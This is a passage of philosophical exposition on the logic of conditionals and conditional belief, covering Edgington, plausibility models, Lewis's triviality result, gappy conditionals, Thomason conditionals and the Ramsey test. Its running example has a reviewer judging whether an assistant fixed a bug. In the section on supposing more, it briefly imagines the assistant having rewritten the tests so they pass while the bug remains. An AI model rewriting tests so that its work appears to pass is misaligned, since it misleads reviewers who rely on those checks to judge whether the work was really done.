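Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, makes the same point with an opinion poll. An honest voter agrees that Labour won't win the election, but rejects the statement that if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service. On the material reading, this voter is as inconsistent as someone who accepts that a thing is red and square but denies that it is red. On the same reading, a voter who is only 90% sure that Labour will lose would still have to be at least 90% sure of every conditional that begins "if Labour wins".

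Paul Grice defended the material conditional by distinguishing what is false from what is true but misleading. If I know that John is in the bar, I can say truly but unhelpfully that he is either in the bar or in the library. Edgington accepts this account of "or", because when a pollster asks me whether that sentence is true, I should say yes. But the voter still says no to the conditional, even though the pollster asks only for opinions, not helpful remarks. In his own defence of the material conditional, Frank Jackson adds that people should assert a conditional only if they would still believe it after learning that its "if" part is true. Edgington replies that there is no sign that people believe the material conditional but hold back from asserting it.

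The material reading also gives wrong results when a negated conditional is part of a longer sentence. Edgington credits W. D. Hart with the following "proof" that God exists. The first premise is that if there is no God, then it is false that my prayers will be answered if I pray. The second is that I don't pray. On the material reading, "my prayers will be answered if I pray" is true because I don't pray. The "then" part of the first premise is therefore false, so its "if" part must be false too, and God exists. An atheist who doesn't pray can accept both premises, so the material reading of "if" must be at fault.

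### Conditional belief and plausibility

The suppositional formulas need more structure than a set of open worlds. A plausibility ordering ranks the worlds that the agent has not ruled out for certain, from most to least plausible, and allows ties. The definition, which Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic I*, sets out in full, is:

B(q | p) is true if and only if q is true at all the most plausible worlds where p is true.

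Plain belief is the special case in which p is a logical truth, so Bq requires q to be true at the most plausible worlds overall. The definition is based on Frank Ramsey's test for a conditional, in which one supposes the "if" part and sees whether one then accepts the rest. In 2004, Oliver Board studied a version of these models in which the ordering can differ from world to world. Baltag and Smets (2006), in *Conditional Doxastic Models*, gave a complete logic of conditional belief for a related kind of model, which they showed to be equivalent to a version of the standard theory of belief revision.

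Suppose the reviewer considers three worlds possible. The labels start afresh here.

- In w₁ the tests fail and the bug is not fixed.
- In w₂ the tests pass and the bug is fixed.
- In w₃ the tests pass and the bug is not fixed.

She finds w₁ the most plausible in every version of the model, and only the order of w₂ and w₃ changes.

| Formula | w₂ above w₃ | w₃ above w₂ | w₂ and w₃ tied |
|---|---|---|---|
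| B¬t and B¬f | true | true | true |
| B(t → f) | true | true | true |
| t → ¬Bf | true | true | true |
| t → B¬f | true | true | true |
| ¬B(t → f) | false | false | false |
| B¬(t → f) | false | false | false |
| ¬B(f ∣ t) | false | true | true |
| B(¬f ∣ t) | false | true | false |

With w₂ above w₃, the most plausible world where the tests pass is w₂, so B(f | t) is true. This reviewer thinks that the repair failed but trusts the tests, so she would not say either of the English sentences. Yet t → ¬Bf and t → B¬f are both true of her. If we swap w₂ and w₃, she distrusts the tests and would say both sentences, but ¬B(t → f) and B¬(t → f) are still false. Only the last two formulas depend on her opinion of the tests. They differ in the case of the tie, because a reviewer with no idea what a pass would show does not believe f given t, but does not believe ¬f given t either.

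The swap also proves that no formula built from t, f, the truth-functional connectives and plain belief B can define B(f | t). Plain beliefs depend only on w₁ in both orders, so every such formula, however many belief operators it contains, has the same truth value at each world before and after the swap. B(f | t), however, changes from true to false. Adding an operator for what is true in all three worlds makes no difference, because the swap doesn't change the set of worlds. Van Benthem (2004), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, also concludes that conditional belief needs its own operator, because although logicians can often restrict an operator to the p-worlds by rewriting the formula, this fails for plain belief.

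Demey's *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* makes the language more expressive by adding an operator for what is true at all strictly more plausible worlds. If the ordering is the same at all the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart, that operator and knowledge together can define B(f | t). Under this definition, the agent knows that f is true at any world where t is true but is false at all strictly more plausible worlds.

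Pacuit gives an example in which two people agree on everything except their conditional beliefs. Two coins lie in separate drawers, and Ann and Bob both believe that both coins show heads. Ann thinks that the coins are independent, so on the supposition that the first shows tails, she still believes that the second shows heads. Bob thinks that the coins are correlated, so on the same supposition he believes that the second shows tails. The ordering of the less plausible worlds represents what each person thinks about the connection between the coins.

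Conditional belief and belief in the material conditional are still related. B(f | t) implies B(t → f), because f must then be true in any of the most plausible worlds where t is true. The converse holds if the reviewer does not believe ¬t, because some of her most plausible worlds are then t-worlds, and believing t → f ensures that f is true in them. This explains why the material conditional seems right so often. If an informant tells us only that John is in the bar or the library, we leave both places open and can safely conclude that if he isn't in the bar, he is in the library. Edgington explains the appeal of such inferences in the same way, and observes that they fail when someone believes the "or" sentence only because they believe one half of it. If a reliable clock shows eight, I may believe that it is eight, and so that it is eight or eleven, but not that if it isn't eight, it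 is eleven.

### Where the "if" goes

Both of the reviewer's sentences seem able to mean either ¬B(f | t) or B(¬f | t), although the "if" is outside "believe" in one and inside it in the other. Angelika Kratzer's theory of conditionals offers an explanation. On this theory, an "if"-clause restricts an operator elsewhere in the sentence, such as "likely" in "it's likely that if Russia needs foreign aid, Georgia will join the E.U.". If "believe" is such an operator, an "if"-clause in either position can restrict it to the worlds where the tests pass.

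Rothschild, in *Capturing the Relationship between Conditionals and Conditional Probability with a Trivalent Semantics*, doubts that Kratzer's account works everywhere. We can also say "it's likely to be true that if Russia needs foreign aid, Georgia will join the E.U.", and it is hard to see how the "if"-clause could restrict "likely" when it is embedded under "true". People also judge how probable a conditional is when the sentence contains no operator for the clause to restrict. Kratzer's account is attractive for the reviewer's two sentences, but these cases show why many theorists still want "if t, f" to have a meaning of its own.

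### Supposing more, and learning

A conditional belief can disappear when the supposition becomes more specific. A reviewer who trusts the tests has B(f | t), but on the supposition that the tests pass *and* the assistant has rewritten them, she may believe that the bug is still there. Conditional belief also differs in this respect from t → f, which, if true, remains true when further conditions are added to t.

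Plausibility models do guarantee a weaker property, rational monotonicity. If an agent believes q on the supposition p, and p does not lead it to rule out r, then it also believes q on the supposition p ∧ r. Pacuit reports a counterexample from Stalnaker. Ann believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. On the supposition that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she still believes that Satie is French, and she doesn't rule out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, since all three might be French. By rational monotonicity, she must still believe that Satie is French when she supposes that Verdi is a compatriot of both. But on that supposition, all three might just as well be Italian. Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to give up the assumption that an agent can compare any two worlds for plausibility.

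Supposing something also differs from learning it. Van Benthem describes conditional beliefs as encoding in advance what an agent would believe if it learned certain things, but adds that the match is not perfect. Learning t changes the agent's beliefs, so it can change the truth value of a sentence that mentions them. Supposing and learning give the same result for a plain fact such as f, and differ only in conditionals about the speaker's own beliefs, such as those about the speaker's own ignorance.

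Non-belief is a practical problem for machines because a list of what a system believes does not include what it fails to believe. *Conditional Beliefs in Action* (Schwering, 2016) develops a logic for agents such as robots. A robot might believe that a box is empty and that if it isn't, it most plausibly contains a gift. A second operator expresses that a given set of conditional beliefs, together with its logical consequences, is *all* that the agent believes. With that operator, a program can derive ¬B(f | t) when no belief supports f on the supposition t.

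### Degrees of confidence

Belief comes in degrees, and Edgington's own account of conditionals is about confidence. To judge how likely it is that if t, f, the reviewer sets aside the possibilities in which t is false and considers how likely f is among the rest. If her confidence is precise enough for numbers, it is the conditional probability

P(f | t) = P(t ∧ f) / P(t).

The table gives numerical counterparts of the three versions of the model.

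| | Trusts the tests | Distrusts the tests | Undecided about the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(w₁): tests fail, bug remains | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(w₂): tests pass, bug fixed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| P(w₃): tests pass, bug remains | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| P(t → f) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| P(f ∣ t) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The reviewer who distrusts the tests gives the material conditional a probability of 0.92 because she expects the tests to fail, but her confidence that the bug is fixed if they pass is only 0.20. Disbelieving the conditional now means having low confidence in it, and not believing it means not having high confidence in it. The undecided reviewer, at 0.50, doesn't believe the conditional but doesn't disbelieve it either.

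Edgington uses a fair die to show the same difference. The probability that it lands on six if it lands on an even number is 1/3. The material conditional is true on 1, 3, 5 and 6, so its probability is 2/3, which nobody would give as the answer. But Edgington does not define conditional confidence as a ratio of probabilities, because people often know how likely f is given t without having thought about how likely t is. They do this when they weigh up an action by asking what will happen if they take it.

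The fraction has no value if P(t) is zero, whereas a plausibility ordering still ranks the t-worlds even if the agent is sure that none of them is actual. The Popper–Rényi theory avoids the problem by taking conditional probability as basic. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, use a finite version of it to model conditional belief and compare the results with plausibility models. In a plausibility model, an agent that believes q and believes r on some supposition also believes q ∧ r on that supposition, but this can fail if belief only requires a probability above, say, 0.9.

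### Lewis's triviality result

The reviewer's confidence in "if t, f" should be the probability that it is true, if it expresses a proposition. Stalnaker suggested defining the conditional as the proposition whose probability is always P(f | t). David Lewis proved in 1976 that no such proposition exists, apart from trivial cases.

For the reviewer who trusts the tests, P(f | t) is 0.80, but no set of worlds in her three-world model has that probability, since the possible totals are 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.90, 0.92, 0.98 and 1. We could split w₁ into several worlds, with the conditional true in some of them and false in others. Let c be the resulting proposition, true at w₂, false at w₃ and true in test-failing worlds with a total probability of 0.72, so that the probability of c is 0.80.

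Rothschild gives a short variant of Lewis's proof that shows why this cannot work in general. Suppose the reviewer learns that "the tests fail" and c are not both true. She discards worlds with a total probability of 0.72, which leaves 0.28, so the probability of c is now 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. But she has discarded no world where the tests pass, so P(f | t) is still 0.80. The probability of c therefore no longer matches her conditional confidence, as it did before. The same argument rules out any other candidate for c that is true in some test-failing worlds with positive probability.

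The proof assumes that "if t, f" expresses the same proposition before and after the reviewer learns something. A theorist can reject this assumption and let the proposition depend on the speaker's information, although Rothschild notes that further results are a problem for that view too. Stalnaker and Lewis gave up the link with conditional probability. Stalnaker continued to defend truth conditions based on possible worlds, while Lewis defended the material conditional. Ernest Adams kept the link and denied that conditionals are, strictly speaking, propositions.

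### Edgington's case against truth conditions

Edgington agrees with Adams but argues without algebra. Suppose "if A, B" has truth conditions. If these depend on more than the truth values of A and B, then at least one combination of those values must leave the conditional's truth open. She considers each combination in turn.

If A and B are both true, the truth of "if A, B" is settled, because someone who is sure of both cannot doubt it. If A is true and B is false, the conditional clearly fails. For the case where A is false and B is true, Edgington imagines that John claims to have posted a reply that she never received. She isn't sure whether he posted it, but she is certain that if he did, she didn't receive it. She couldn't be certain of this if the conditional's truth, in the case where he never posted it, depended on some further fact, such as what happens in the most similar world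 where he did. For the case where both are false, suppose we know that John and Mary spent the evening together but not whether they went to a party. We are certain that if John went, Mary did, and again no further fact could make us doubt it.

So if conditionals have truth conditions, these must be truth-functional, which makes "if" the material conditional. The opinion poll example has already ruled that out, so Edgington concludes that conditionals have no truth conditions. To believe "if t, f" is to believe f within the supposition that t, which is different from believing some third proposition outright. A theorist who lets the proposition vary with the speaker's information can resist this argument too, because the further fact then need not be something the speaker is unsure of. Edgington's assumption that the conditional is either true or false in every row of her table can also be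 challenged.

### A conditional with gaps

Cantwell (2008), in *The Logic of Conditional Negation*, defends a conditional, written here as t ⇒ f, that has no truth value when its "if" part is false. Negation works as it did for K*, the version of "knows" with partial truth values.

| t | f | t ⇒ f | ¬(t ⇒ f) | t ⇒ ¬f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | true |
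| false | true or false | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The last two columns are identical, so denying "if t, f" amounts to asserting "if t, not f". In Cantwell's example, a speaker says that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, Jack Ruby did. Someone who replies "No, you're wrong" isn't claiming that Oswald was innocent, and can go on to say that if Oswald didn't do it, Castro did. In the same way, the reviewer can disbelieve t ⇒ f without believing that the tests pass. The equivalence also explains why hearers move the negation in "I don't believe that if the tests pass, the bug is fixed" down to "fixed".

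Cantwell's principle is that to believe a sentence is to believe that it is true *if* it has a truth value. In a plausibility model, we can apply this by checking whether the sentence is true in all the most plausible worlds where it has a truth value. We can't use the most plausible worlds overall, because t ⇒ f is gappy and has no truth value in w₁, the reviewer's most plausible world. The most plausible worlds where t ⇒ f has a truth value are the most plausible t-worlds, so B(t ⇒ f) is equivalent to B(f | t), and B¬(t ⇒ f) is equivalent to B(¬f | t).

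Rothschild makes the corresponding change to probability, following a proposal by Bruno de Finetti from the 1930s. The extended probability of a sentence is the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is either true or false. For the reviewer who trusts the tests, the extended probability of t ⇒ f is 0.08/0.10, or 0.80, which equals her conditional confidence. Lewis's proof doesn't apply because there are no worlds where the tests fail and t ⇒ f is true, so she has none to discard.

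Rothschild borrows an example from Grice. Yog and Zog have played a hundred games of chess without a draw. Yog had white in 90 of them and won 80, and he lost all ten games with black. For a randomly chosen game, the probability that Yog won if he had white is 80/90, or 8/9. The probability that he had black if he lost is 10/20, or 1/2. The second conditional is the contrapositive of the first, so as material conditionals they are equivalent, and each has a probability of 9/10. The gappy conditional gives the intuitive answers, 8/9 and 1/2.

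It is less clear whether gaps match our judgments of truth. In *Indicative conditionals* (Cantwell 2006), the test is whether we would tell the speaker "you were right" or "you were wrong". When someone claims that if Jim went to the party, Mary went too, but Jim never went, we say neither. But Rothschild imagines that Bob is made of paper and his office is on fire. "If Bob is in his office, he's going to go up in flames" sounds true, even if Bob is on holiday in Mexico.

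### Conditionals inside longer sentences

The formula B(q | p) is a complete sentence about an agent, so it can appear anywhere a sentence can. For example, we can write that the assistant believes that the reviewer lacks a certain conditional belief. But the operator doesn't provide a formula for "if p, q" on its own, so it can't express belief in a disjunction of conditionals. Suppose the reviewer says "either the bug is fixed if the unit tests pass, or it's fixed if the integration tests pass, but I can't remember which". If f means that the bug is fixed, and u and i mean that the unit and integration tests pass, then B(f | u) ∨ B(f | i) says that she has one of the two conditional beliefs. She may have neither, even though she believes the disjunction.

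Edgington's view has the same difficulty, which Lewis gave as his reason for rejecting the view that conditionals lack truth conditions. Edgington answers that the material conditional also handles embedded conditionals badly. It makes "(if A, B) or (if not A, B)" a logical truth, so a reviewer who rejects "if the tests pass, the bug is fixed" would have to accept "if the tests fail, the bug is fixed". Others have argued that conditionals only appear to embed and that we can always rephrase the sentences in which they seem to. Cantwell replies that conditionals embed too systematically for this to be right, as in "the antidote works if every girl who was bitten survived if she received it".

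Gappy conditionals embed freely, but the logic changes. Cantwell cannot define a valid argument as one that preserves truth, because "if Jim took the exam, he passed" would then imply that Jim took the exam. Cantwell instead defines a valid argument as one whose conclusion is false only if one of its premises is false. On this definition the usual rules for "and", "or" and "if" still hold, but contraposition and disjunctive syllogism (the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B) fail when their parts contain conditionals. The sentence (t ⇒ f) ∨ (¬t ⇒ f) is still never false, but because disjunctive syllogism fails, the reviewer can reject its first half without having to accept the second.

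Conjunctions of conditionals are harder to handle. The reviewer who trusts the tests is 80% confident of the first half of "if the tests pass, the bug is fixed, and if they fail, it isn't", and certain of the second. But in every world one of the two conditionals has no truth value, and on the tables that Cantwell and Rothschild use, a conjunction is true only if both parts are true. This conjunction is false at w₃ and undefined at w₁ and w₂, so it is never true and its extended probability is zero. Recording two separate conditional beliefs, B(f | t) and B(¬f | ¬t), avoids the problem, because no single formula then has to be true both where the tests pass and where they fail.

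## Believing that one would miss the truth: "If she is deceiving me, I do not believe it"

A conditional can also have the same proposition in its "if" part and under "believe". Someone who thinks that Sally is very clever might say "If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it". Let d stand for "Sally is deceiving me" and B for the speaker's beliefs. The "if" part is d and the "then" part is ¬Bd. *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test* (Willer 2010) adapts this sentence from an example by Richmond Thomason, which Bas van Fraassen discussed in a 1980 review of Brian Ellis's *Rational Belief Systems*. Philosophers now call such sentences Thomason conditionals. A common version is "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it". David Lewis's variant is "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it", and Frank Jackson's is "If Reagan is bald, no one outside his immediate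 family knows it".

These sentences all sound sensible, because a modest person accepts that they will miss some truths. But the sentences conflict with the best-known account of how people decide whether to accept a conditional.

### The Ramsey test and Moore's paradox

The account comes from Frank Ramsey's 1929 footnote about two people who disagree about whether q is true if p is, and who are both unsure about p. Ramsey writes that they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and debating q on that basis. He also describes them as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. *Ramsey's conditionals* (Günther and Sisti, 2022) describes two theories of conditionals that grew out of this footnote. Ernest Adams started from the remark about degrees of belief and held that we accept "if p, q" when the probability of q given p is high. Robert Stalnaker developed a version with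 possible worlds, in which you add p to your beliefs, make whatever changes consistency requires, and then consider whether q is true. Philosophers call this procedure the Ramsey test.

To apply the test to the sentence about Sally, I add d to my beliefs and ask whether ¬Bd is true. But I have just added d, so it seems that I believe it, and the sentence fails the test.

This reasoning relies on Moore's paradox. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" has the form p ∧ ¬Bp and is absurd to assert, although it may well be true. Swanson points out in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* that it isn't odd for someone else to say of me "it's raining but he doesn't believe it", even though this arguably expresses the same proposition.

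In the logic KD45, a rational agent cannot believe p ∧ ¬Bp. An agent that did would believe both p and ¬Bp. By positive introspection (axiom 4) it would also believe Bp, and axiom D forbids believing both Bp and ¬Bp. The reverse case, ¬p ∧ Bp, is "it isn't raining, but I believe that it is". An agent that believed this would believe both ¬p and Bp. In KD45, an agent that believes Bp also believes p, so this agent would believe both p and ¬p, which D also forbids.

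But we can easily *suppose* either sentence. In Swanson's example, I wonder whether to accept that it's raining. If it's raining and I don't accept it, I won't look for my umbrella and will get wet. If it isn't raining and I do accept it, I'll only waste a little time looking for it. So I look for the umbrella. This is good reasoning, and it starts from two suppositions that I couldn't rationally believe.

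### From the test to omniscience

*Ramsey + Moore = God* (Chalmers and Hájek, 2007) turns the difficulty into a general argument against one version of the test, which says that "if p, q" is acceptable to a person if and only if they would accept q if they accepted p and considered q. The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose that a rational person accepts p and considers "I believe p". To reject it would be to accept "p and I do not believe p", and to suspend judgment would be irrational for similar reasons. So the person accepts "I believe p".
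2. By the test, "if p, I believe p" is acceptable to this person, whatever p is.
3. Suppose instead that the person accepts "I believe p" and considers p. To reject p would be to accept "not-p and I believe p", and suspending judgment is again no better. So the person accepts p.
4. By the test, "if I believe p, p" is acceptable too, whatever p is.
5. Anyone who accepts every conditional of the first kind should accept that they are omniscient, and anyone who accepts every conditional of the second kind should accept that they are infallible.

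Two instances are enough to show that something has gone wrong. By step 2, I should accept both "if the number of stars is even, I believe that it is even" and "if the number of stars is odd, I believe that it is odd". Since the number is either even or odd, I would have to conclude that I have a belief about which it is, although I know that I have none.

Chalmers and Hájek blame this version of the test and think Ramsey's remark about degrees of belief offers a better one. David Barnett answers that the person should accept p only *hypothetically* and consider q on that basis. This is closer to Ramsey's wording, but it doesn't explain how accepting something hypothetically differs from accepting it. In *Becker, Ramsey, and Hi-world Semantics*, Tsai (2016) also objects that both versions are circular, because they explain "if" with the phrase "were they to accept", which is itself conditional.

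### Willer's proof that supposing is not believing

Willer gives a proof that supposing p cannot in general put us in the state we would be in if we believed p. Let S be the set of sentences an agent believes, together with all their logical consequences, and let S + p be the result of supposing p. The proof uses six premises.

| Premise | Content |
|---|---|
| Ramsey test | "If p, q" is acceptable in S if and only if q is in S + p |
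| Success | p is in S + p |
| Consistency | S + p is consistent, unless ¬p is a logical truth |
| Reflectivity | A belief state that contains p also contains Bp, and one that lacks p contains ¬Bp |
| Modesty | For some S, and some p whose negation is not a logical truth, "if p, ¬Bp" is acceptable in S |
| Supposing as believing | S + p is always a belief state |

By Modesty, there is a state S in which some sentence of this kind is acceptable, such as "if d, ¬Bd". S + d then contains ¬Bd by the Ramsey test and d by Success. If S + d is a belief state, it also contains Bd by Reflectivity. Since S + d contains both Bd and ¬Bd, ¬d must be a logical truth by Consistency. But it is not a logical truth that Sally is honest, so at least one premise is false.

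Willer rejects the last premise. Success and Consistency are minimal requirements on supposing, Reflectivity explains Moore's paradox, and Modesty follows because people sensibly accept Thomason conditionals.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defends the rejected premise. Someone choosing between options supposes each in turn, and Levi thinks this is useful because supposing an option leads to the same state as coming to believe that one will take it. If the two led to different states, it would be unclear why supposing is a guide to what we should believe or do.

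A defender of Levi's view could give up Reflectivity instead. The proof uses only the half that corresponds to axiom 4, which says that a belief state containing p also contains Bp. Levi excludes claims about what might be true from belief states. But as Willer points out, Levi would count "I believe that p" as a biographical remark, which can be true or false, so Levi can't exclude it for the same reason. Giving up Reflectivity is easier for an agent with poor introspection, such as a coding assistant, but we would then need another explanation of why it should not believe Moore's sentence.

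An older result by Fuhrmann is similar, but it concerns beliefs about what might be true. It also depends on Preservation, the premise that supposing something compatible with our beliefs doesn't remove any of them. Most authors responded by rejecting Preservation. Willer's proof doesn't use that premise, so rejecting it doesn't block the proof.

### An argument against modus ponens

Willer also uses the sentence about Sally to argue against modus ponens, the rule that q follows from "if p, q" and p. If the rule is valid, anyone who accepts "if p, q" is committed to the material conditional p → q. Suppose a speaker accepts the first two lines below.

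1. If d, ¬Bd (the Thomason conditional).
2. ¬(d ∧ ¬Bd) (the negation of Moore's sentence).
3. d → ¬Bd (from line 1, by modus ponens).
4. d → Bd (from line 2).
5. ¬d (from lines 3 and 4).

The speaker has inferred that Sally is honest from the fact that she is clever enough to deceive them. Willer concludes that modus ponens is unreliable for modest agents. Vann McGee had already proposed counterexamples to the rule in which the "then" part is itself a conditional. Critics have used that feature to defend modus ponens, but Willer's example lacks it.

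Line 2 is the weak point. Moore's paradox shows that a rational agent does not believe d ∧ ¬Bd, or ¬B(d ∧ ¬Bd). Accepting line 2 requires the agent to believe that d ∧ ¬Bd is false, or B¬(d ∧ ¬Bd). Willer gets from the first claim to the second with the principle that a rational agent must accept a sentence's negation when accepting the sentence would be absurd, and not merely unsupported. But line 2 is equivalent to line 4, so the speaker would have to believe that Sally isn't deceiving them undetected. Someone with no view about Sally has no reason to believe this, and in KD45 they don't believe it. If they leave open one world where d is true and one where it is false, Bd is false at both, so d ∧ ¬Bd is true at a world they leave open. Accepting line 2 for every proposition would also bring back the omniscience that Chalmers and Hájek found absurd. It seems better to reject line 2 than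 to give up modus ponens.

### Keeping suppositions apart from beliefs

Willer's first argument doesn't depend on line 2, so we still need an account of supposing. Stalnaker had already warned in 1984 against confusing a supposition with what one would come to believe on learning that it is true. When we learn something, we normally also learn that we have learned it, but we can suppose something without supposing that we have learned it.

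Swanson develops this idea while keeping the standard view that to suppose something is to accept it temporarily. If I suppose that it's raining and that I don't accept it, I am aware of what I'm doing, so I also accept that I accept that it's raining. These acceptances contradict each other. Swanson's solution is that I accept the supposition in order to reason from it, but accept the claim about my own state only because I notice what I have supposed. The two acceptances have no reason in common, so I keep them separate and don't combine them in an argument. Without this separation, a request to suppose that it's raining would be the same as a request to suppose that it's raining *and that I believe it*, but the two are clearly different.

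Leitgeb (2010), in *God − Moore = Ramsey*, agrees that the test Chalmers and Hájek attack is incorrect, but argues that a test based on supposing can avoid the problem without using probabilities. Leitgeb still regards the test they attack as a good approximation, which it should be if the two tests differ only for sentences about the speaker's own mind.

The trouble may come from the test that Chalmers and Hájek attack rather than from Moore's paradox. To apply it, I have to imagine consciously accepting d, so what I imagine already includes a conscious belief. On this diagnosis, "I believe d" passes the test because I was told to suppose that I believe d, when I should have supposed only d.

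In Willer's own semantics, an information state is a pair ⟨s₁, s₂⟩, where s₁ is the set of worlds compatible with what the agent is currently assuming and s₂ is the set compatible with what the agent believes. The rules for the sentences we need are as follows.

- Supposing d removes the worlds where d is false from s₁ and leaves s₂ alone.
- Bd passes if d is true throughout s₂. Otherwise ¬Bd passes.
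- "If p, q" passes if, once the agent has supposed p, supposing q as well changes nothing.
- Accepting d removes the worlds where d is false from s₁ and then copies the result into s₂.

Let d be true at w₁ and false at w₂, and let the agent start with both worlds in both sets. Supposing d gives ⟨{w₁}, {w₁, w₂}⟩. Because w₂ is still in the second set, ¬Bd passes, and so does the Thomason conditional. Accepting d gives ⟨{w₁}, {w₁}⟩, where Bd passes. The agent can therefore suppose Moore's sentence but cannot accept it. Willer answers Levi's question about usefulness in the same way. If the agent later learns d, the information they supposed becomes part of what they believe, even though their overall state differs from the one they were in when they supposed it.

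The two sets also explain a contrast that Seth Yalcin noticed. "If it's raining and I don't believe that it is, there is a truth I don't believe" is fine, but "if it's raining and it might not be raining" sounds wrong however the sentence continues. Willer proposes that "might" depends on s₁, from which the supposition has removed the dry worlds, while "believe" depends on s₂.

### Supposing and learning in English

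Willer adds a second conditional, "if I learn that p, q", in which the agent first accepts p. Modus ponens holds for this conditional even on Willer's view, and Thomason examples are unacceptable when phrased with it. For instance, "If I learn that Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it" sounds terrible.

English speakers often leave out "I learn that" after "if". In one of Tsai's examples, I wonder whether there is a bomb in the room. I can say "if there is, I'll get out at once", but also "if there is, I'll be blown up". Both sound acceptable, although I can't both escape and be blown up. Tsai explains the contrast with two readings of "I". To judge a conditional, I imagine a stand-in for myself who knows the "if" part. In the first sentence "I" refers to the stand-in, who knows about the bomb, and in the second it refers to me as I am, unaware of it. If "I" refers to the stand-in,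 "if p, I believe p" is true and doesn't imply that I am omniscient. It would imply that only if "I" referred to me as I am, and we have no reason to accept it on that reading.

### Conditional probability

Chalmers and Hájek suggest accepting "if p, q" when the conditional probability P(q | p) is high. The table gives two speakers' probabilities for three possibilities. Both think Sally is probably honest but disagree about how good she would be at deceiving them.

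| | Thinks Sally is clever | Thinks Sally is clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| P(Sally is honest) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(she is deceiving me and I will find out) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| P(she is deceiving me and I will never find out) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| P(I will never find out ∣ she is deceiving me) | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The first speaker can accept "if Sally is deceiving me, I'll never find out", because its conditional probability is 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. The second should reject it. Neither has to claim omniscience, since even the second speaker gives "if Sally is deceiving me, I'll find out" a probability of only 0.80.

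For the present-tense sentence, by contrast, if both speakers are certain that they don't now believe d, then P(¬Bd | d) is 1 for both of them, no matter how clever Sally is.

Leitgeb warns that the probabilistic test runs into similar trouble unless we read it as a test about supposing. If P(q | d) were the confidence I would have in q after learning d, then P(¬Bd | d) would be close to 0, because I would be aware of believing d. So the 1 in the previous paragraph has to be my confidence under a supposition.

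For the same reason, learning d involves more than raising its probability to 1 and adjusting the other probabilities by the usual formula. Someone who did only that would become certain of d while remaining certain of ¬Bd, which is Moore's paradox again. In *Tenable conditionals*, Williams (2010) describes an ideal agent who receives the information that there is a ball in front of her. If she updates on that proposition alone, her beliefs about what she believes may no longer be accurate, so her total information must include more than the fact about the ball.

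### What the inner B describes

Plausibility models, which rank worlds from most to least plausible, already distinguish supposing something from learning it. Suppose Sally is honest in v₁ and deceiving the speaker in v₂, and the speaker finds v₁ more plausible. The speaker can't tell which world is actual, so the ranking is the same at both. Bd is false at both worlds because d is false at v₁, the most plausible world.

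B(¬Bd | d) is true if ¬Bd is true at v₂, the most plausible world where d is true. Even at v₂, the inner B describes the speaker's present beliefs, which rank v₁, where d is false, as the most plausible world. So ¬Bd is true at v₂, and B(¬Bd | d) is true.

If the speaker now learns d from a source they trust completely, we delete v₁. The most plausible remaining world is v₂, so Bd becomes true at v₂. The speaker's beliefs have changed there, while the facts about Sally remain the same. Baltag and Smets call conditional belief *static* revision because it captures an agent's changing beliefs about an unchanging world. *Dynamic* revision, by contrast, accounts for the fact that a change of belief also changes the world.

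Logics with an operator for learning therefore can't keep Success unrestricted. If a friend tells me "Sally is deceiving you and you don't believe it", the friend may be right, but the second half becomes false once I accept what the friend said. *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision* concludes that such a logic must restrict Success to static revision or to sentences that are not about beliefs.

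*Thomason (Un)conditionals* (Soria Ruiz, 2017) considers a similar solution, which evaluates the speaker's ignorance at each of the supposed worlds, but finds a problem with it. Many theories treat an "if" clause as restricting a body of information, and require that no world compatible with the information leaves open possibilities that the information rules out. After we restrict the information to worlds where d is true, no world in it should leave open that d is false, but ¬Bd is true only at worlds that do. The plausibility model avoids this problem because the supposition restricts only the outer operator. The model would face the problem only if supposing d replaced the speaker's beliefs, the assumption that Willer's proof refutes.

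Plausibility models are less helpful with "if I believe p, p". If I don't believe p and have perfect introspection, Bp is false at every world I consider possible, so B(p | Bp) and B(¬p | Bp) are both vacuously true. I don't have to think that I am infallible, but the formulas don't show how reliable I take my beliefs to be. Willer handles this case by temporarily removing the worlds where p is false from s₂ but leaving them in s₁. The agent then has to assume that they believe p, but not that p is true.

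### "I would never find out"

The result for B(¬Bd | d) did not depend on Sally's cleverness. Suppose the ranking is the same at all the worlds the agent considers possible. If the agent doesn't believe a proposition p, ¬Bp is true at all of these worlds, including the most plausible ones where p is true, so B(¬Bp | p) is true. If the agent does believe p, Bp is true at all of them, so B(¬Bp | p) is false. In such models, B(¬Bp | p) is therefore equivalent to ¬Bp. Willer's semantics has the same limitation for any p that the agent leaves open. Willer says that the sentence about Sally is acceptable only if the speaker also has no good reason to expect to be informed of her deception, but the formal rules don't represent this second condition.

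Soria Ruiz thinks that English works similarly. In his example, an employee with very reserved colleagues thinks "if my coworkers hate me, I have absolutely no idea". The employee has no idea either way, so the sentence amounts to "whether or not my coworkers hate me, I have absolutely no idea". The word "if" can mean "whether", as in "I am not sure if they fought". On this view, Thomason conditionals aren't really conditionals and don't support Modesty. This would explain why their contrapositives are so bad, as in "if I know that my coworkers hate me, they don't".

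The proposal fits the reserved colleagues, but it leaves out the prediction in Sally's case: a speaker who adds "because she is so clever" predicts that her deception would succeed. "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it" is also about the future, while B(¬Bd | d) describes only the speaker's present beliefs.

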